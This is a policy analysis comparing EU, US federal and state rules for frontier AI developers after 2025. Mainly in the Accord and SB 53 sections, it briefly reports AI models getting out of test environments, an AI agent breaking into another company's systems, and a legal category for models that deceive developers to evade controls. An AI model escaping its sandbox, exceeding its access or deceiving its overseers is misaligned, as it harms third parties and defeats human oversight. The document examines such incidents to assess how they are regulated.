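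Touzet suggested that the AI Office concentrate its small staff on the developers of the most capable models, which seems the best use of their time. The office also has inexpensive sources of help, and one good tip from an employee could save investigators months of questions. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on other companies' models, and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

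The Commission rejects the idea that the law is weak. It argues that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report. Cornelißen quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that developers should "get their house in order". He also mentioned that the Commission could recall models, which it had not previously done in connection with specific incidents. In October Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps".

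These statements are mostly about what the Commission can do, but the critics doubt that it will. The formal requests are the better reply, because the Commission sent them quickly and followed up when the companies' voluntary documents were inadequate. It hasn't yet had to take a step that a large American company would fight in court.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the obvious place to look for signs that American pressure weakened the AI Act. The US Mission asked for a pause to the Act in April 2025, and the European Commission proposed the Omnibus that November. When it explained the proposal, the Commission wrote that most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates.

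| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
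| Duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus did relatively little for American companies as model developers, which suggests that Washington was not its main cause. The rules that the US Mission had complained about kept their original dates, and American companies became liable to fines under them a week after the Omnibus took effect. The new ban on sexual images also tightened the rules in an area where the Commission had been investigating X since January 2026, over such images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

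The delays fit the demands of European industry much better. Many of the companies that faced the high-risk rules make machines, medical equipment and other regulated products, and a lot of them are European. Talks broke down mainly over the requirements for machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The American letter was about other subjects. The European companies behind the "Stop the Clock" letter had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for most high-risk uses and a year for AI inside products.

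The delay also had a practical reason. MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025) reports that in October 2025 most technical standards were still drafts and many member states had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies can't easily comply with unfinished standards, so even a supporter of the Act could have wanted more time. This was less of a problem for the duties of model providers, because the code was already available.

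American pressure may still have contributed. American companies also sell high-risk systems and benefit from the delay. The Commission, facing tariff threats, also had a reason to show that it could reduce regulatory burdens. Meta and xAI probably gained most when lawmakers deleted the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", but the power was unclear and unused, so lawmakers had good reasons to remove it without any American request.

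On balance, European industry's lobbying and the missing standards explain the Omnibus fairly well, and American pressure explains little more. It is harder to tell whether American pressure has affected enforcement, because the Commission can treat a company leniently without changing any law or telling anyone.

The Commission's conduct under other laws suggests that it will act against American companies even when relations are bad. It opened the Grok investigation a month after the American visa bans. It announced the fine on Google in July despite more than a year of tariff threats, and Trump responded that the EU would pay "a very big price". However, those cases relied on laws with a clearer scope and on more experienced teams. An AI Act case would be the first of its kind and would involve a dispute about internal testing that the Commission could lose.

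The American threat may also be less frightening now. European officials hope that Trump is weaker after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their hope concerns a global agreement on AI, but a weaker president might also find it harder to punish Europe for fining an American firm.

The decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first good test. A delay past January would, on its own, be weak evidence of American influence, because an office with 38 safety staff has a lot of technical material to read and an unsettled legal question to answer. It would be more suspicious if the Commission dropped the matter soon after a new tariff threat without requiring changes or explaining why.

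## Whether American rules now do the same work

While the Commission was assessing their replies about the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic were also to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord they had signed with President Trump. The accord suggests that the US government had not given up on AI safety or left it to Europe. California had also had a binding law since January, and much of what it requires is in the European code too.

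### What Washington dropped, and what it kept

When Trump revoked the Biden executive order in January 2025, he ended the only federal duty on developers to report their training runs and safety tests. No federal law has replaced it. But he left the 2023 White House commitments alone and kept the Commerce Department's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their models before and after release, and it continued to work with both companies.

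Washington dropped one legal duty and, for more than a year, showed little interest in asking companies for anything new. But in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models. According to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, CAISI will assess the models' capabilities and security before their public release. For these companies, the agreements are more concrete than the 2023 pledge on outside testing, which didn't specify who the testers would be. However, CAISI is not a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

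The executive order of 2 June went further by inviting every developer of the most capable models to submit them for government review. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to join, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster. The clearinghouse is meant to find software vulnerabilities and get them fixed. About a week earlier, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had written that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation. The order fits that view because a company can decline both invitations, as Meta did for a while.

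The government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. A group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump on 9 September, welcoming the administration's efforts but asking it to publish the framework and develop it openly (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If outsiders don't know what officials ask for, they can't compare the reviews with the code or tell whether officials have stopped asking. There may still be good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a published list of questions about bioweapons would help people trying to make such weapons.

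### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Musk signed for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Amodei for Anthropic. The other three were Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text is about a page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

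1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
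4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The clause about hacking is a response to the summer's incidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three signatories had recently disclosed cases of their models getting out of test environments.

In some ways the Accord is stronger than the 2023 White House commitments, which didn't require anyone to audit the companies or any board to read the results. It is also narrower. Its four layers don't include publishing anything about a model, sharing information about risks with the government or protecting a model's weights from theft. They also don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

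The White House announced no means of enforcement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC has the most obvious route to enforcing a voluntary promise, because it can sue a company that deceives the public about its own practices. It could still sue over the Accord, but only if a company had misled people, so a company that openly abandoned the Accord might be safe.

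The signatories don't agree on what they signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text is compatible with either view, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Biden's officials used similar language in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calling the pledges they had secured "an important bridge to government action", but Congress never turned those pledges into law.

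Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler is right about the Accord. The objection also applies to the code, where each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can tell a company in Europe that its criteria aren't good enough.

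The Accord also covers a different set of companies. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents in full. Meta and Nvidia signed only the Accord, while Microsoft and Amazon signed only the code.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and agreed on dates for the six companies, which the White House published that evening. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates.

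| What each company needs | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that those controls have to meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of its board (the companies only "aim" for this) | 31 January 2027 |

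These deadlines cover only setup. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies don't appear to have promised to publish the findings. A company could meet every date by hiring a firm, announcing a plan and adopting standards it wrote itself. Still, the 2023 commitments had no dates, and in January it will be fairly easy to ask each company who its auditor is.

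The officials at the meeting belong to the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force whose appointment Ruberry reported in October in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one vice-chair is Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, who warned technology companies in 2025 against weakening Americans' privacy or speech to please foreign regulators. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the period runs from early October, the report is due around early February 2027, just after the last deadline. The officials who follow up on the Accord therefore also have a mandate to keep binding rules light, and a few well-publicised audits would help them argue that such rules aren't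 needed.

### California and New York

The states have done what Washington has not and written duties into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

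- write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish their reasons within 30 days if they make a material change to it;
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally;
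- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who do.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The state can therefore sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise in its framework, but the company can leave the promise out or remove it later with an explanation. Anthropic's commitment to stop even if other developers did not, for instance, was in its voluntary scaling policy, and the company dropped it two months after SB 53 took effect.

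*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the theory behind the law. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Ziosi and co-authors think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

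SB 53's treatment of loss of control illustrates the second worry. A company's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Read strictly, that would exclude an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured no one. A separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls might cover some of these cases. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is injured.

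New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. The legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and the state will set up an office in its financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Ziosi's report.

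American companies also face private lawsuits. After the Hugging Face break-in, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a class action against OpenAI under California's computer fraud law. It argues that OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing out that the AI acted on its own, according to Duball. A large damages award might change how companies test their models more than any of the penalties above would, but courts have barely begun to decide who is liable for what an AI agent does.

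### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single light federal standard, but Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put a similar provision into that year's defence bill also failed.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on whether the lawsuits succeed. The Colorado law that the department and xAI are challenging covers algorithmic discrimination, a very different subject from SB 53's.

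The White House also sent Congress a proposal. According to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it would have federal law override (pre-empt) state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body. It was still a proposal in July 2026. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation on AI safety. His opposition makes pre-emption harder to pass, because many members of Congress are reluctant to cancel state rules without a federal rule to replace them.

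SB 53 was still in force in November, when Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors published their advice on how California should implement it.

### The three side by side

The table compares the code's safety chapter, together with the parts of the AI Act behind it, with the Accord and SB 53.

| | EU code and AI Act | The Accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Code: companies that sign. Act: any provider in the EU, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Six companies that signed | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million |
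| **What they disclose, and to whom** | Framework, model reports and incidents to the AI Office; summaries to the public only where necessary | Audit and control reports to a committee of the company's own board | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the state |
| **Who checks** | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators with some exceptions | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | State officials; no compulsory outside evaluator |
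| **What happens on breach** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company also broke the Act; possible withdrawal of the model | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **How easily it can be undone** | A company can leave the code at any time; changing the Act takes a new EU law | A company or a president can simply lose interest | By the state legislature, a court or an act of Congress |

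The European penalties are far larger. Alphabet could face a European fine of about $12 billion, and it takes in $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. A company that broke SB 53 many times would pay more than $1 million, and it would also have to explain itself in public, which may worry it more than the money. But a developer that considered only the legal penalties would focus far more on the EU's rules than on California's.

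California's SB 53 goes further than the EU's AI Act on the internal use of models. The AI Act may not cover what a company does with a model before release. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to report those risks to the state, whether or not they have released the models. This may be the clearest legal duty anywhere that applies to unreleased models.

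### Did the Americans borrow from the code?

If American lawmakers had copied the code, Europe would deserve some credit for the American rules too. The evidence for this is thin.

The Accord's text, as reported, doesn't mention Europe. Its structure resembles the code's chapter on governance, which also asks for internal oversight, independent assurance and supervision by a board or similar body. But both look like the standard way that banks and other large companies organise risk management, in which one team runs the controls, another checks them and auditors check both. A 2019 privacy settlement with the FTC had also required one signatory, Meta (then Facebook), to appoint compliance officers, accept an independent assessor and create an independent privacy committee on its board. Since Zuckerberg was involved in the conversation that led to the Accord, that settlement is at least as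 plausible a model as a European code his company refused to sign. This is a guess based on the resemblance, which could be a coincidence.

The case for borrowing is somewhat stronger for SB 53, but the timing weakens it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the main transparency duties on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the final code. He could have read the code's earlier public drafts, and METR's template shows that one document can satisfy much of both the code and the law. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors trace the law's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, commissioned by the governor and published that June. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead that report, so he is well placed to know its influence but also has some reason to credit it.

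The law's details look American as well. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is the one in Biden's executive order, not the EU's. Before the EU's experts had produced a first draft of the code, Wiener had proposed compulsory safety plans and incident reports in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the code as compliance with state rules, but the state did not do so. SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents but has no such provision for European ones.

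New York's lawmakers borrowed from California. California's SB 53 and the EU code are probably alike because both drew on the safety frameworks that companies had been writing since 2023 and on the promises those companies made in Seoul. If so, the similarity is weak evidence of a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape American law.

### How much is left for Europe to do

American rules now account for much of what the optimists credited to Europe. Public reporting is the clearest example. The code only partly preserves the companies' 2023 promise to publish reports on their models, while California's SB 53 turns much of that promise into law for catastrophic risks. SB 53 also binds Meta, which refused to sign the code. California could seek penalties from the start of 2026, while the Commission had to wait until August. So if OpenAI or Google kept publishing safety reports that spring,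 fear of a European fine is a poor explanation.

It is harder to say who deserves credit for testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The companies were doing it before either law existed, both laws now expect it, and CAISI does some of it with help from government experts whom no European office can match. European rules probably add little to this testing for companies that have agreements with CAISI.

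The code adds more in other areas. Only the code makes companies examine the risk of harmful manipulation. It is also the only one that commits them, with exceptions, to having outsiders evaluate the model itself. The Accord's auditors will assess a company's controls, so they could find that it followed all its procedures without learning whether its model was dangerous. No American regulator in this comparison can demand a model's weights to run its own tests, or order a company to take a model off the market because its safeguards are inadequate.

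The other argument for Europe is that the American rules may not last. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. The Accord depends on six competing companies and on the interest of a president who opposes legislation and leaves office in January 2029. SB 53 is more durable, but Congress could override it with a single bill, and the White House has already asked it to. Losing any of these rules would not change a company's duties in the EU.

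European law can also change. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, and the EU could use the same procedure to soften the duties on model developers. American officials can drop the Accord on their own, but to get the EU duties softened they would have to persuade the Commission, the Parliament and most member states, which they haven't done so far.

Sceptics are therefore right that Europe's role in holding American companies to their old promises has shrunk since 2025, mostly because of California. That role would quickly grow again if Congress overrode the state laws. That would leave the companies' agreements with Washington and the AI Act, and only the AI Act carries a penalty for breaking it.
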